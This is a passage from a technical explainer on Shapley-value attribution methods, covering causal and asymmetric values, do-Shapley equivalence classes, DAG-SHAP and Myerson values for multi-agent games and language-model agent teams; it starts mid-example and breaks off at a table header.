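In the loan example, A must come before B. If A and B each have a weight of 1 and C has a weight of 2, the candidates for third place in the order A, B, C are B and C, so third place contributes 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The first two places each have one candidate and contribute 1, so the product is 4/3. The same calculation gives 8/9 for A, C, B and 4/9 for C, A, B. Dividing each product by their sum gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The attributions for A, B and C become 10, 35 and 7. As C's weight increases from very small to very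 large, its attribution rises from 4 to 10, while A's doesn't change. Lee and colleagues call this check priority sweeping, and use it to find attributions that depend heavily on the weights.

With equal weights, every factor is 1 and the formula gives Faigle and Kern's value. If there are also no precedence constraints, it gives the Shapley value. When the players form layers, with everyone in one layer preceding everyone in the next, it gives the older weighted Shapley value. The first case requires the number of candidates in the numerator. Without it, equal weights would give the order A, B, C a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3, because B and C would be equally likely to come last.

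Nobody can list the allowed orders of hundreds of players, so Lee and colleagues sample them with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which makes small random changes and accepts each with a suitable probability:

1. Start with any allowed order.
2. Pick two adjacent players at random, in positions k and k + 1.
3. If the graph requires one to precede the other, leave them alone.
4. Otherwise, find the average weight of the candidates at step k before and after a swap. Swap the players with probability equal to the first average divided by the second, or with certainty if this exceeds 1.
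5. Repeat, discard the early orders, and keep one order at regular intervals after that.

For example, going from A, B, C to A, C, B changes the candidates at step 2 from B alone to A and C. Their average weight rises from 1 to 1.5, so the swap has a probability of 2/3, which is the ratio of the two orders' probabilities. Calculating this requires only the candidates at position k and no runs of the model. In tests, the number of sampling steps needed for reliable samples grew roughly with the square of the number of players. On games with a known answer, a few hundred orders gave a small error, and the method remained practical with 8,192 players.

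### Who should get the credit for an interaction?

Analysts usually put causes first because they want causes to get more credit. This works when features carry overlapping information, since the interaction is then negative and reduces the later feature's credit. A positive interaction increases the later feature's credit instead. In an example from Kelen and colleagues, a root cause X₁ and an independent factor Y produce X₂ = X₁ + 2Y, and the target is (X₁ + X₂)². X₁ and Y contribute equally to the target, but with X₁ first, X₂ gets three times as much credit as X₁, measured by how much of the target's variance each explains.

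Correlation does not show which kind of interaction is present. In data on violent crime in US communities, Kelen and colleagues looked at the share of residents aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who had never married. Alone, these features explain 7.58% and 9.22% of the variance. Together they explain 22.70%, well over the sum of 16.80%, even though their correlation of 0.79 would suggest that they overlap. Whichever feature is added second therefore gets far more credit than it would alone.

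Heskes and colleagues show that declaring a causal order can change the attributions even when the causal link has zero strength. Take a model that returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, where the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the inputs differ, the output is 1/2 above average, and the Shapley value gives 1/4 to each. If the analyst declares the first input a cause of the second, the attributions become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, although the model and data have not changed. Lee and colleagues build this outcome into their axioms, one of which gives the credit for a single dividend only to members of the coalition that do not cause any other member.

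Kelen and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. The order then makes no difference if the features are independent, and most of the remaining interactions are overlaps if they are dependent. Switching to additive models raised the unexplained share of the variance only from 38% to 41% on the crime data, but from 63% to 83% on air pollution data. This approach also replaces the model, so it does not help anyone who has to explain an existing one.

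A better defense is that asymmetric values measure how much each input adds when the inputs become known in the given order. In the example with two inputs, the first alone gives no information about the output and the second then determines it, so 0 and 1/2 are the right values. Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear sequence in time, because people tend to credit or blame the first event in a chain. This defense is convincing for genes and tumor stage, or for sensor readings. It does not justify treating the values as measures of how much the model relies on each input, since the order does not come from the model.

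An analyst can measure how much depends on that choice by calculating the values with causes first and again with causes last. In the loan example, savings gets 10 points with causes first and 22 with causes last. The difference is the 12-point interaction with income, and the model doesn't determine which of the two features should get it.

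## What does a full causal graph add?

A full causal graph shows why two features are correlated, which a causal order does not. Season and temperature are correlated because season affects temperature, but two symptoms may be correlated only because the same disease causes both. With the graph, an analyst can work out how setting some features would affect the rest. The analyst can then build this causal knowledge into the coalition values and keep every joining order.

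### Intervening in every order

The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues are the ordinary Shapley values of the game in which v(S) is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] minus the average output. If the graph has no hidden common causes, one can estimate a coalition's value by simulation:

1. Go through the features from causes to effects.
2. Give each feature in the coalition its value in the case to explain.
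3. Draw every other feature from its distribution given the current values of its direct causes.
4. Run the model on the result, and average over many draws.

Setting a feature can therefore change its effects but never its causes.

In the earlier rental example, the model adds 100 rentals per degree and ignores season, and its prediction for a 22-degree day in July is 700 above average. Heskes and colleagues show that four causal structures can produce the same correlation between an ignored feature and a used one. With the numbers of the rental example, the attributions of the two features are:

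| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ignored feature affects the used one | 0 and 700 | 500 and 200 | 500 and 200 |
| The used feature affects the ignored one | 0 and 700 | 500 and 200 | 0 and 700 |
| A hidden factor affects both | 0 and 700 | 500 and 200 | 0 and 700 |
| Each affects the other | 0 and 700 | 500 and 200 | 500 and 200 |

Season and temperature are an example of the first row. For the last two rows, Heskes and colleagues use obesity and sleep apnea, which might share a genetic cause or might make each other worse. A causal order can't distinguish these two cases because neither feature comes first in either. Because causal Shapley values include every joining order, they also satisfy all four Shapley axioms and don't change when a causal link of zero strength is declared.

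Heskes and colleagues also accept a partial order of groups in place of the whole graph. For each group, the analyst states whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. If there is a hidden common cause, setting one member does not change the others. If the members affect one another, the others shift as they would under ordinary conditioning.

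### Direct and indirect effects

When a feature joins a coalition, its contribution is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average output when the feature takes its actual value and the features still absent keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when their distribution also changes in response to that value. Averaging each effect over all orders in which the features can join gives every feature a direct and an indirect attribution.

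Suppose a second rental model also adds 300 rentals in July whatever the temperature, so its prediction for the same day is 1,000 above average.

| Joining order | Season, direct | Season, indirect | Temperature, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season first | 300 | 1,000 | −300 |
| Temperature first | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Average | 300 | 500 | 200 |

Temperature has no indirect effect because it does not change the season. Under marginal filling-in, the values of absent features do not depend on the features that are present, so all effects are direct. The attributions are then 300 for season and 700 for temperature.

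### The dispute over marginal filling-in

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum intervene only on the model's input values, so the causal graph of the outside world does not affect their explanations. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features. They object that filling in features from their marginal distribution misses the effect of a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts through other features.

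Their other argument, from psychology, is that people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal in the circumstances. A temperature of 13 degrees, for example, is mild for December but cool for October. Heskes and colleagues trained a model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared its predictions for October 10 and December 3, 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values were almost the same for the two days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, and the causal values to both season and temperature. The example shows that the methods differ as intended, but Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to determine which explanation serves people better.

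The right choice depends on what the reader could change. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the program uses should get the marginal answer. Credit for season would mislead the engineer, because deleting the season column from the first rental model would not change any prediction. A loan applicant who asks how more education would have affected the score needs the causal answer, because the extra education would probably have raised income too.

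All three advocates of marginal filling-in later took a similar view of causal influence in general. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) conclude that a variable's influence depends on the type of intervention considered, and that several notions of influence coexist for good reasons.

### Coalitions that the graph makes redundant

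Using interventions instead of filling in absent features from their marginal distribution changes what the Shapley values measure. After that choice, the same graph can also reduce the number of evaluations needed without changing those values. This works best when the explained quantity is a real outcome rather than a model's output. The do-Shapley value, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, covers this case with v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the outcome.

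Suppose an employee's training (X1) affects skill (X2), skill affects sales (X3), and sales determine the bonus (Y), so the graph is the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y. Setting training to this employee's level raises the expected bonus to 2 above the average. Setting skill raises it to 5 above, and setting sales raises it to 9 above. Once skill is set, also setting training makes no difference, because training affects the bonus only through skill. The coalition of training and skill therefore has value 5, and every coalition that includes sales has value 9.

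*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses such redundancies to avoid repeated evaluations. The paper defines a set as irreducible if each of its variables reaches the outcome by a path that avoids the others in the set. Any coalition reduces to an irreducible set with the same value, so the method evaluates that set once and caches the result for every coalition that reduces to it.

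Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, describe all the coalitions that share an irreducible set. The irreducible set itself is the smallest of them, called the basis. The largest, called the closure, adds every variable whose paths to the outcome all pass through the basis. Everything between the basis and the closure has the same value and belongs to the same equivalence class. Each coalition belongs to exactly one class, so the Shapley formula becomes a sum over classes:

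φ(i) = Σ over all classes c of v(c) × w(i, c)

Witter and colleagues give the weights w(i, c) as sums of Shapley weights, and these sums simplify. Let b be the number of variables in the basis and m the number outside the closure.

- If i is in the basis, the weight is (b − 1)! m! / (b + m)!.
- If i is outside the closure, the weight is −b! (m − 1)! / (b + m)!.
- If i is in the closure but not in the basis, the weight is 0.

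These expressions match those that Skibski and colleagues found for connected coalitions, except that the variables outside the closure replace the neighbors. The same argument about joining orders explains both.

The eight coalitions of the chain form four classes:

| Basis | Other coalitions in the class | Value | Weight for X1 | Weight for X2 | Weight for X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
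| X1 | none | 2 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| X2 | X1X2 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| X3 | X1X3, X2X3, X1X2X3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up gives 0.67 for training, 2.17 for skill and 6.17 for sales, a total of 9. Four evaluations have replaced eight, and the attributions are exactly the Shapley values of the full game. One can check them by splitting the 9 points into steps. All three variables share the first 2 points, skill and sales share the next 3, and sales alone gets the last 4. (This check works only because the values rise along the chain.)

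Training and sales interact even though no edge joins them, with a dividend of 9 − 2 − 9 = −2, so the saving does not come from missing interactions. If an analyst used the chain as the graph in Myerson's restricted game, the coalition of training and sales would be worth 11 instead of 9, and the attributions would be 1, 1.5 and 6.5. A causal graph shows which interventions block others, so analysts can't simply use it as a graph of interactions.

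### Finding the classes

Sorting all 2ⁿ coalitions into classes would defeat the purpose. Witter and colleagues avoid this by visiting only closed sets, meaning sets that are their own closure:

1. Remove any variable that has no path to the outcome, since its attribution is 0.
2. Start with the set of all remaining variables, which is closed.
3. Find its basis by deleting the arrows into its members and keeping the members that can still reach the outcome.
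4. Remove one member of the basis. The result is always another closed set. Do this for each member of the basis in turn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every new closed set until only the empty set remains.
6. Evaluate one coalition from each class and add up the weighted values.

In the chain, the full set has the basis X3. Removing X3 leaves X1X2, whose basis is X2. Removing X2 leaves X1, and removing X1 leaves the empty set. The algorithm never visits the other four coalitions.

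With r classes, n variables and e arrows, the running time is O(r(n + e + T)), where T is the time needed to evaluate one coalition. It is therefore linear in the number of classes, but that number depends heavily on the graph. For 15 variables, counting the empty set, the number of classes is:

| Causal graph on 15 variables | Classes |
|---|---|
| One chain that ends in the outcome | 16 |
| Three chains of five that each end in the outcome | 216 |
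| 14 causes of one variable, which alone affects the outcome | 16,385 |
| One cause of 14 variables, which all affect the outcome directly | 32,767 |
| Every variable affects the outcome directly | 32,768 |

Long chains save the most evaluations. The single root cause in the fourth row saves just one, because setting it is redundant only if all 14 of its effects are set too.

Witter and colleagues learned causal graphs from 156 tabular data sets and found that the number of classes was often well below 2ⁿ. For graphs with too many classes, their estimator explores neighboring classes and never evaluates the same one twice. As the budget approached the number of classes, its error fell several orders of magnitude below that of the best general estimators. Once the budget covered every class, only rounding error remained, while the general estimators were still inexact at twice that budget.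 These tests assumed each learned graph was correct, so they measure only the accuracy of the calculation.

The earlier caching method also saves evaluations on random graphs. When Parafita and colleagues included each possible arrow with 10% probability, the share of coalitions they had to evaluate fell toward 10% as the graphs grew to 20 variables. On somewhat denser graphs, the method was about ten times faster than using no cache and twice as fast as using an ordinary cache. In a test with 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders, the time fell only from 26 minutes to 21. In a graph that large, random orders seldom produce two coalitions that reduce to the same set.

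### Can the data determine the values?

Even a correct graph may leave a coalition's value undetermined. Suppose a hidden factor U can affect both X and Y, and both U and the noise in Y average 0. Consider two possible worlds in which X equals U. In the first, Y equals X − U plus noise. In the second, Y is noise alone. The two worlds produce identical data, because X − U is always 0 in that data. But setting X to 1 raises the average of Y to 1 in the first world and leaves it at 0 in the second.

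A value is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the data determine it, whatever form the equations take. Every coalition's value is identifiable when there are no hidden common causes. Hidden common causes can make some values unidentifiable, so each has to be checked, and the ID algorithm can do this for any single intervention. Parafita and colleagues ran the check on each new coalition as it came up, so a calculation could fail after hours of work.

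Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of setting each variable on its own is identifiable, then so is the effect of setting any combination, and hence every do-Shapley value. They do this by showing that if the effect of setting some group is not identifiable, then neither is the effect of setting some single variable in that group's closure. An analyst therefore needs only n checks, one per variable, and can run them before training anything. If one fails, the analyst needs stronger assumptions about the equations or extra data, such as measurements of an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the variable in question.

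Passing the checks means that a formula exists for each coalition, but each coalition may need a different formula. In one example from Parafita and colleagues, age affects both education and salary. To find the effect of setting education to a given level, one takes the expected salary at that level for each age, then averages over the ages in the population. Deriving and fitting a separate formula for each of thousands of coalitions is impractical. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, a set of equations that generates each variable from its direct causes and random noise. If the model reproduces the distribution of the data, it gives the right answer for every identifiable intervention, even if its equations differ from the true ones. In their simulations, models that fit the data better also gave more accurate attributions, and a linear model did worst.

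The attributions for a real outcome add up to an expected value, so if someone earns $4,000 more than expected for their age, education and seniority, none of that $4,000 is attributed to those three features. Parafita and colleagues prove that it can be attributed to a separate noise term if the noise is additive and no hidden factor affects both salary and its causes.

### When every feature is a direct input

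These savings disappear for most trained models. A model's output is a function of its inputs, so each input has its own arrow to the output. That arrow bypasses all the other features, so every coalition is irreducible. If a model predicts the bonus from training, skill and sales, all eight coalitions need their own evaluation, even though the chain still describes how the three features affect one another.

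Adding just two arrows to the chain doubles the number of classes. An arrow from training to the bonus raises it from four to six, and another from skill to the bonus raises it to eight.

Parafita and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect it to matter little in practice, because real outcomes rarely depend directly on all of their causes. They also advise against giving a model inputs whose effects other inputs already transmit, because such inputs encourage overfitting. That advice is reasonable for someone designing a model, but a bank that has to explain last year's credit decisions can't change the inputs. It can still delete the arrow from any input that the model demonstrably ignores. For existing models, then, the causal graph mostly changes what the attributions mean, and the number of evaluations stays the same.

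### Credit on edges

Setting a whole variable doesn't distinguish between what it inherited from its causes and what it added itself. Suppose an exact copy of X lies between X and the outcome. Setting X, its copy or both has the same effect, so each gets half the credit, although the copy adds nothing.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the distinction with trains. Train A is late, which delays train B, which delays train C. If B had run on time, C would have been less late, so in one sense B has a large influence. But B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it added to the one inherited from A. To measure this, they assign Shapley values to each variable's own noise instead of to the variable itself, so a variable that exactly copies another gets zero. The drawback is that this requires knowing the equations that relate the variables, since different equations can fit the same graph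 and data but give different contributions.

Another approach assigns credit to the graph's arrows. Shapley Flow, an earlier method, passes credit along them so that the credit crossing any cut between the causes and the output equals the change in the prediction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that this allows only variables without causes of their own to introduce credit. Train B would only pass on A's credit, and its own added delay would get none. Giving each variable's own contribution a separate node might solve this but would make the graph larger.

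DAG-SHAP treats each arrow in the causal graph as a player. When an arrow joins a coalition, the effect receives the cause's actual value through that arrow, while the cause's other arrows stay unchanged. An arrow into a variable must join before any arrow out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the credit assigned to its outgoing arrows.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, X1 is 1, and X2 equals X1 plus a part of its own, which is also 1, so X2 is 2. The model returns the larger of X1 and X2. At the baseline, X1 and X2's own part are both 0. Three orders of the arrows are possible:

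| Joining order of the arrows | X1 → X2 adds | X1 → output adds | X2 → output adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → output, X2 → output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → output, X1 → output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 → output, X1 → X2, X2 → output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

X1 gets 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and X2 gets 1, which matches what each of them added. Causal Shapley values would give 0.5 to X1 and 1.5 to X2, because setting X2 to 2 also counts the part it inherited. (The figures in the paper itself are 3/2 and 1/2 for DAG-SHAP. They combine a starting output of 0 with an average value for X2's own part.)

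Putting causes first also gives 1 and 1 here, but the two methods would differ if the model multiplied the features. The output would still be 2, and putting causes first would still give each feature 1. DAG-SHAP would give X1 4/3 and X2 2/3, because the arrow from X1 to the output can be added after X2's arrow and so receive part of the credit for their interaction. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they think a cause should be able to receive credit for interacting with its effects.

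The comparison used one synthetic and two real data sets. The table shows each method's mean absolute difference from a benchmark, with neural networks as the models.

| Method | Synthetic data | US census incomes | US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal, all orders | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Causes first | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

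This evidence is weaker than it looks because the benchmark is very close to the definition of DAG-SHAP. Sun and colleagues built it by splitting each cause into copies with one outgoing arrow each, putting causes first, and adding up the copies' attributions. The results therefore mainly confirm that the software calculates what it should. They do not show that people who want a causal explanation should prefer the one DAG-SHAP gives.

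The method also has more players when the graph has more arrows than features. With 100 features and 200 arrows, explaining one case from 128 sampled orders took about a minute on 128 processor threads, and two independent runs differed by about 5%.

### Impossible combinations

An intervention can produce a case that could never occur. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a bank that discriminates against women. The bank checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Half of the applicants have bad credit and would always fail a check, while the rest would always pass. The function being explained is the probability of getting the loan given three features: gender, credit, and whether the applicant failed a check.

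Bob has bad credit, failed the check and did not get the loan. To value the coalition that contains only the failed check, we set that feature to "yes" and leave credit distributed as it is in the population, because a failed check does not cause bad credit. Half of the simulated applicants then have good credit and a failed check, which is impossible, so the function is undefined for them. The same happens when the coalition also includes gender. Both coalitions enter the Shapley formula for every feature, so all three of Bob's causal attributions are undefined.

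Alice also has bad credit and did not get the loan, but she has no failed check on record. Setting that feature to "no" is compatible with good credit, so her attributions are finite. Ignoring the graph and drawing every absent feature independently makes the attributions undefined for both applicants. Marginal attributions, which fill in absent features from complete rows of data, would be finite for Alice and undefined for Bob, as the causal values are.

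A trained model would hide the problem, because it returns a number for any input. Suppose a model matched the bank's probabilities on all possible applicants. Bob's chance of a loan is about 23 percentage points below average. If the model happened to return 0 for the impossible applicants, credit would contribute −15 points, the failed check −16 and gender +8. If it returned 1, credit would contribute −40 points, and the failed check would appear to have raised Bob's chance by 9. The data could not show which explanation is right.

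Conditional filling-in avoids the problem, since everyone who failed a check has bad credit. Putting causes first also avoids it, because credit is then always set before the failed check. That order would give Bob −34 points for credit, +11 for gender and about +0.5 for the failed check. DAG-SHAP does not avoid the problem, because the arrow from the failed check to the output can join before the arrow from credit to the output, so the model can still receive a failed check together with good credit. An analyst who wants to keep all the joining orders can at least look for simulated cases that break known rules, and leave out a feature that only records a consequence of other features.

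Leaving out the failed check makes the values finite for both applicants, but Urbaniak and colleagues object that credit still gets more of the blame than gender for Alice's rejection (0.174 to 0.107), although the bank probably never looked at her credit. They propose a measure that changes one feature while keeping some intermediate facts as they were, such as the absence of a failed check. This measure ranks gender above credit (0.263 to 0.199), but it requires a complete causal model that can simulate such counterfactuals. A graph and a data set alone are not enough.

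## How can the structure be read off the rules of a game?

A game's written rules show how its parts affect each other, whereas almost any causal graph of the outside world can be disputed. For example, if a fighter with no health cannot act, its attack power makes no difference once its health is zero. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez use facts like this to draw the graph for Myerson's restricted game. They explain a team's performance rather than a model's output, so the players in their coalition game are parts of the team's members.

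### Policies and attributes as players

An agent is a program that acts in a simulated environment, and its policy is the rule or trained network that chooses its actions. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) treated each agent as one player. They defined a coalition's value as the average reward when only its agents took part, and estimated the Shapley values by sampling coalitions. This gives one number per agent, which ranks the agents but does not show why one of them matters.

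Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez treat each agent's policy and each of its attributes as separate players. In their example, a football manager uses a strong defender with poor shooting accuracy as the only forward. The defender contributes little, but only because playing forward makes no use of his strengths. Separate attributions for policies and attributes can reveal such a mismatch, but they make the coalition game much larger. Three agents with four attributes each become 15 players instead of 3, so there are 32,768 coalitions instead of 8.

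A simulator cannot run a match with part of an agent missing, so every absent player needs a replacement. Heuillet and colleagues tried three replacements for an absent agent: copying the actions of a randomly chosen teammate, acting at random, and doing nothing. According to Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez, doing nothing worked best, so they use it for absent policies. They set absent attributes to zero. This replacement rule depends on the environment, because the replacements together must give the empty coalition a value of zero.

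### Six rules for drawing the graph

The protocol first sorts each agent's attributes. Dynamic attributes, such as current health, change during a match and are not players. The static ones fall into three types:

- A necessary attribute is one the agent cannot do without. Removing it from any coalition has the same effect as removing the agent's policy and all its attributes.
- An active attribute matters only when the agent acts. In football, shooting accuracy matters only when the agent shoots.
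- A passive attribute matters when something else acts on the agent, as resistance to pushes does.

Six rules then produce what Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez call a Hierarchical Knowledge Graph:

1. Join all active attributes of the same agent to one another.
2. Join each active attribute to the agent's policy.
3. Join each necessary attribute to the agent's policy.
4. Join all necessary attributes to one another, including those of different agents.
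5. Join all passive attributes of the same agent to one another.
6. Join each passive attribute to the agent's necessary attributes.

The only edges between agents connect their necessary attributes. The skills of different agents can still interact. A midfielder's passing accuracy may well interact with a forward's ball control, but only if both are on the field and playing. The interaction therefore belongs to a larger coalition that also contains both players' policies and necessary attributes, and that coalition is connected.

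Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez acknowledge that the template will not suit every system, since attributes can interact in ways it does not allow for. An analyst can also place an attribute too high or too low in the hierarchy, and one of these two errors makes the results wrong.

### From 32,768 evaluations to 1,000

Their test case is Arena, a combat game between two teams, each with a Warrior, a Mage and a Priest. Every agent has four attributes: maximum health (100), attack power (10), healing power (5) and control chance (0.5). The Warrior's blow takes 10 points of health from an enemy, which is the Warrior's attack power. The Mage can put an enemy to sleep for a turn, with probability

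control chance × (1 + attack power / 20)

or 0.75 with the default numbers. The Priest restores 5 points to a teammate. Some attributes have no use, such as the Warrior's healing power.

Maximum health is necessary, because an agent that starts with no health is dead. The other three attributes are active, so there are no passive attributes. In the graph, the three health attributes form a triangle. Each also connects to its agent's policy, and that policy and the agent's three active attributes all connect to one another.

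The rules leave each agent with only ten distinguishable states:

| What the coalition contains | States |
|---|---|
| No health, whatever else is present | 1 |
| Health but no policy | 1 |
| Health and policy, with any subset of the three active attributes | 8 |

A dead agent does nothing, so its policy and skills don't matter. An agent with health but no policy stands idle, so its skills don't matter either, though it can still take hits. Three agents with ten states each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of states.

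Counting connected coalitions gives the same number. There are 999 connected coalitions that contain at least one agent's health, and the empty coalition makes 1,000. Another 45 connected coalitions, such as the Warrior's policy with its attack power, contain no agent's health. The rules already give these a value of zero, because the whole team is dead.

The Myerson value equals the Shapley value here, at least when simple written policies control both teams. All the health attributes are joined, so in any coalition the living agents and everything attached to them form one connected part. Every other part is worth zero, and removing it does not change the match. The coalition's value is therefore the sum of its parts' values, which makes the restricted game identical to the original.

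An analyst could also use the formulas for each role. The Warrior can be dead, harmless or attacking, and the Priest can be dead, harmless or healing. The Mage can be dead, harmless, casting with attack power, or casting without it. That makes only 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. The protocol ignores these formulas, which makes it less efficient here but easier to apply to games whose formulas are complicated or unknown.

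### What the comparison found

Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez gave each team one of four policies. The random policy picks targets at random, the smart policy follows a fixed list of priorities, the idle policy does nothing, and the fourth is a trained network. For each of the 16 pairings, they calculated all 15 attributions with and without the graph, using 72 simulations. This requires about 2.4 million matches per pairing without the graph and 72,000 with it.

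The graph made the calculation 19 to 66 times faster. For the trained network against the smart policy, for example, the time fell from almost 17 hours to 25 minutes. Only 1 of the 240 attributions differed significantly between the two methods. That attribution was for the Priest's control chance, which the Priest never uses, and the two estimates were 0.01 and −0.02.

They conclude that the graph almost perfectly captures the game's structure. The test alone is weak support for this, since failing to detect a difference does not prove that two values are equal. In seven of the pairings, at least one team does nothing, and all 105 pairs of attributions agree to two decimal places. This agreement is convincing because these cases have little or no randomness. In the other pairings, 72 simulations can be too few to detect sizable errors. When both teams used the smart policy, the attribution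 to the Mage's attack power was 0.19 without the graph and 0.27 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing that the methods agree would require choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance and testing whether the true difference is smaller. For the written policies, the argument from the rules is better evidence than any such test.

Checking the graph also required the full calculation that the graph was meant to avoid. Over all 16 pairings, the unrestricted values took about 148 hours to compute and the restricted ones less than 4. When Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez later gave each agent a defense attribute, their computers could handle the 18 players only with the graph. An analyst who can't run the full calculation has to rely on the rules or check a sample of disconnected coalitions. Adding agents soon becomes a problem too, since five agents of the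 Arena type would have 100,000 combinations of states. For larger games, Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez therefore suggest the sampling methods of Tarkowski and colleagues.

### Why health gets nearly all the credit

A match that lasts T rounds scores 100 + 100/T points if the team wins and 100 − 100/T if it loses. A draw, declared after 1,000 rounds, scores 100. The Warrior needs at least 30 rounds to take 300 points of health from the enemy team, so the best possible score is about 103.3. A team that stands idle loses after 30 rounds and scores 96.7, but a team with no health scores zero. The skills together can therefore change the score by less than 7 points, while having health accounts for almost 97.

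The results of the smart team against an idle enemy follow from this. Any living agent secures a draw, so the three health attributes share 100 points equally. The Warrior's health, policy and attack power together turn the draw into a win. This interaction is worth 3.33 points, which the three attributes also share equally, so each gets 1.11. In total, the Warrior's health gets 34.44, its policy and attack power get 1.11 each, and the health attributes of the Mage and the Priest get 33.33 each. These values match the published results.

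The large attributions for health come from the scoring formula and the decision to represent absent health as death, so they reveal little about how teams win. The smaller attributions are more informative because they identify the seven policies and skills that the formulas use: the three policies, the Warrior's and the Mage's attack power, the Mage's control chance and the Priest's healing power.

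### Explaining a trained team

The fourth policy is a single neural network that controls all three agents. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, against idle, random and then smart opponents. It beat all three every time. The Shapley values below leave out health:

| Opponent | Warrior's policy, attack | Mage's policy, control, attack | Priest's policy, healing |
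|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75, 0.73 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.16 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| Smart | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Idle | 0.83, 0.83 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The same network | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.11, 0.11 |

The Warrior matters most against weaker teams, and the Mage when the network plays itself. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez explain that each Mage then keeps the enemy Warrior asleep. They infer from the average score of about 100 that almost all of these matches are draws, although equal numbers of wins and losses would give the same average.

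In the match against the idle enemy, the Warrior's policy and attack power get 0.83 each instead of the expected 1.11, and the Mage's health gets 0.83 more than the Priest's. Splitting an interaction of 3.33 among four players, with the Mage's health as the fourth, would produce exactly these numbers. This suggests that the trained Warrior defeats an idle enemy only if its own Mage is alive. The rules don't require this, so the cause is probably the network, which may never have trained on matches that began without a Mage.

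A trained network also weakens the argument that the graph is exact, because the rules determine what an action does but not what information a policy uses to choose it. A network that receives every agent's attributes as input might choose the Warrior's target based partly on an idle Mage's control chance. In these pairings, comparing against the unrestricted values therefore provides real evidence.

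In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained networks to play Connect Four while randomly hiding the color of some pieces, so that missing information would not have to be replaced with unfamiliar stand-ins. The occupied squares stayed visible, so the network could always make a legal move. Its output for a partly hidden board then gives the coalition's value without a replacement rule. But the network played less well, winning 66% of games against a standard search program when up to half the colors had been hidden in training, compared with 94% for a network trained on complete boards. The method also requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

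### When the rules are communication links

Teams of language models have rules too, but these mostly specify who can send messages to whom. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a stock-trading team of seven agents. Three analysts read the news, prices and company accounts. Three others turn their analyses into a bullish, a bearish and a neutral outlook, and a trader makes the decision. The value of a coalition is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns.

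Xia and colleagues give a value of zero to every coalition that cannot run the workflow. A working coalition needs the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, so only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 coalitions remain. They also reuse outputs, so each analyst runs only once per decision, each outlook agent once for each of the 7 possible sets of analysts, and the trader once for each working coalition. This takes 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 calls to a language model, compared with 448 if every coalition ran from scratch. They report a saving of more than 80%.

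The zero here is an assumption about the workflow, whereas Myerson's rule adds up the values of the parts. The assumption is reasonable for a team without a trader, because that team makes no trades. But a language model asked for a bullish outlook without any analysis might still write one, so zero may be the wrong value in that case.

The zeros also give agents a lot of credit for their position in the system. If every working team performed equally well, the trader would get 9/14 of the credit (64%) and the other six agents about 6% each, even if the trader only passed on a recommendation. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise the general objection that giving zero to teams that cannot run may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

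### Comparing attributions across four layouts

Lu and colleagues tested four attribution methods on teams of agents that solved crafting puzzles, office tasks, research questions and programming problems. The methods were the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values and leave-one-out, the simplest, which changes one agent at a time and measures the effect on the full team. Each team had four or five workers, and two of the four layouts added an orchestrator to assign subtasks and write the final answer.

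| Layout | Who exchanges messages | Graph for the Myerson value |
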